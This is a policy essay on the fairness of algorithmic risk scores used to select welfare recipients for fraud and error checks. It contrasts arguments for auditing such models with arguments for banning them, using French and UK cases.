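*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known case for repairing a model rather than refusing it. An employer who rejects a Black applicant can usually offer a plausible reason, and may not know the real one. Nobody can rerun the interview with a White applicant. With a model, an investigator can change one feature and see what happens to the score, examine the label, and count errors over thousands of cases.

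They add the important condition that the law must make organisations keep the data, the objective and the model, and let investigators see them. They also ask critics to compare a biased algorithm with the people it would replace, who are often biased too. Amsterdam's tests support this, because the city found bias in its caseworkers' decisions as well as in Smart Check.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) take the opposite side in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They object to organisations using machine learning to predict what an individual will do or experience, then basing a decision on the prediction. They find seven flaws that recur across eight real uses. Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, labels may not measure what matters, and the people in the data may differ from those the model is used on. Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all. Errors can fall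 more heavily on some groups in ways that adjusting the model won't fix. The people affected can rarely contest a score, and some will change their behaviour to get a better one.

They argue that because the flaws recur, developers should have to show that a new system has avoided them, and critics shouldn't have to start again with each system. Eight cases can't prove that the flaws are unavoidable. Changing the hospital algorithm's label removed most of its bias, and the trial at Georgia State shows that a programme using predictions about individuals can help them. But the argument about the burden of proof doesn't depend on every system failing. If most systems of one type have had the same faults, an agency that hasn't looked for them has no good reason to think its own system is an exception.

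Amnesty International goes further. In June 2026 it called on all states to prohibit risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule, based mainly on their resemblance to others and not on anything they have done that concretely indicates an offence. It says governments have published remarkably little evidence that such systems work, and argues that neither technical fixes nor human review of the scores gives enough protection. It accepts profiling with safeguards in other areas, so the proposed ban wouldn't cover a university's advising programme.

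Banning the model can lead to more checks on the people the ban is meant to protect. In the first example of Joan's agency, 60 of the 100 highest-scored households had a payment error, compared with 15 in 100 overall. To find 60 errors by lottery, staff would have to check about 400 households, of which about 340 would have correct payments, compared with 40 when using the model. Anyone who thinks checks are harmful has a reason to prefer the model, if it performs that well in use.

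A lottery spreads the burden of checks. If an agency checks a tenth of households at random each year, a particular household has a one in 1,000 chance of being checked three years in a row. A model that relies on lasting facts, such as a disability or an irregular job, could pick the same household every year. The agency could limit this by refusing to check anyone twice within a few years, but it would have no reason to if it cared only about accuracy.

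### The French family-benefits scores

France's family-benefits fund, the CNAF, gives recipient households a score between 0 and 1 and uses it to help choose whom to investigate. In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including Amnesty's French section and the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the practice. They object that a low income, unemployment, a home in a poor neighbourhood and working while disabled all raise a household's score.

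The case partly supports Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues. La Quadrature du Net had obtained the code of older versions and could work out how a change in a household's circumstances affected its score, which nobody can do with an inspector's hunch. But the fund refused to release the version then in use, and an algorithm that an agency keeps secret may be no easier to audit than an inspector.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues' doubts about labels also apply here. Many benefits for poor households depend on changing incomes that recipients must report repeatedly, so these recipients probably make honest mistakes more often than families who get a fixed child benefit. The scores could predict overpayments accurately but measure fraud poorly, because the complicated rules would be causing the errors.

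That suggests a remedy that needs no predictions about individuals. Since March 2025, France has pre-filled much of the income declaration for two of its main benefits, using data that employers and public bodies already report. If this prevents most of the mistakes, there will be fewer for a model to find and less reason to keep it.

More accurate scores wouldn't resolve the legal complaint. Even a model trained on a random sample of French households might give poorer households higher scores, because they may really have more overpayments. The fund would still have to justify treating them unequally by investigating them more often, and Amnesty's objection is strongest on this point. The fund could test its position by comparing how much money it recovers when it selects households by score with how much it recovers when it selects them by lottery. If using the scores recovers only a little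 more, it will be hard to justify.

### The UK's live test

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* says these reviews check whether somebody is being paid too much or too little, or is committing fraud. A label that records only whether a claim was incorrect would combine these three different outcomes.

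In October an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share of those referrals the department upheld, and how the figures differed between groups such as ethnic minorities or disabled people. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply, which gave no figures and said that it doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That is consistent with the November report, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But a review can be stressful and lead to a demand for money, and a promise that staff will make the final decision doesn't help somebody who should never have been reviewed.

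The department has more experience with an older model, which flags suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. In July 2025 it was the only machine-learning model the department was using at scale, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025). Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff reviewed and rejected, or at most about £700 each. To judge whether the model was worthwhile, one would also need to know how many genuine requests it delayed.

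Even the amount of fraud is uncertain. The department estimates that fraud in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021/22 to £0–60 million in 2024/25, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of the department's letter to MPs. The two ranges overlap, so they don't by themselves show that fraud fell. Random checks on advances would narrow the ranges and provide fairer labels for the model, but the department has no formal programme of such checks.

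Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* says that the DWP's advances model discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. The Public Law Project campaigns on this issue and gave evidence to the parliamentary committee that criticised the DWP. The DWP published its own fairness assessment in July 2025. This gives some support to the view that algorithms can be audited, although it took pressure from Parliament and campaigners to get the assessment published.

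The new model could repeat Amsterdam's mistake. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that officials told MPs the AI for case reviews would use details from historical cases. The officials admitted that the AI was biased but said it was still at an early stage of learning. If staff chose those cases because they looked suspicious, the department won't learn about everyone else by adding more of them.

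A live test could still be the right way to find out, if the department designs it well. It would need a group of claims chosen at random, another chosen in the usual way, and reviewers who don't know which claims the model picked, since they might look harder at those. The department would also have to publish the results for different groups of claimants and count the harm that reviews do. If it won't do this, it should stop using the model, because it would be imposing reviews on people without learning whether the scores are any good.

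One recent case shows why counting harm matters. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes Jane, a 64-year-old in Bristol whom the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had classed as unfit for work. The DWP had known since 2018 that she had a history of suicidal thoughts. A review that began in August 2024 led her to attempt suicide, and her doctor told the DWP she was at risk. The DWP began another review less than three months after that one ended, although it is supposed to wait six months, and yet another in November 2026. It has since apologised and told her there will be no more reviews.

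Nothing in the story indicates that a model selected Jane. But her first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. An independent examiner later found that the department had given her wrong advice about the service charges on her flat, one of the matters the review covered. If the department trains a model on past reviews and records only whether each claim was incorrect, Jane's review will count as a success, and the model will learn to select people like her.
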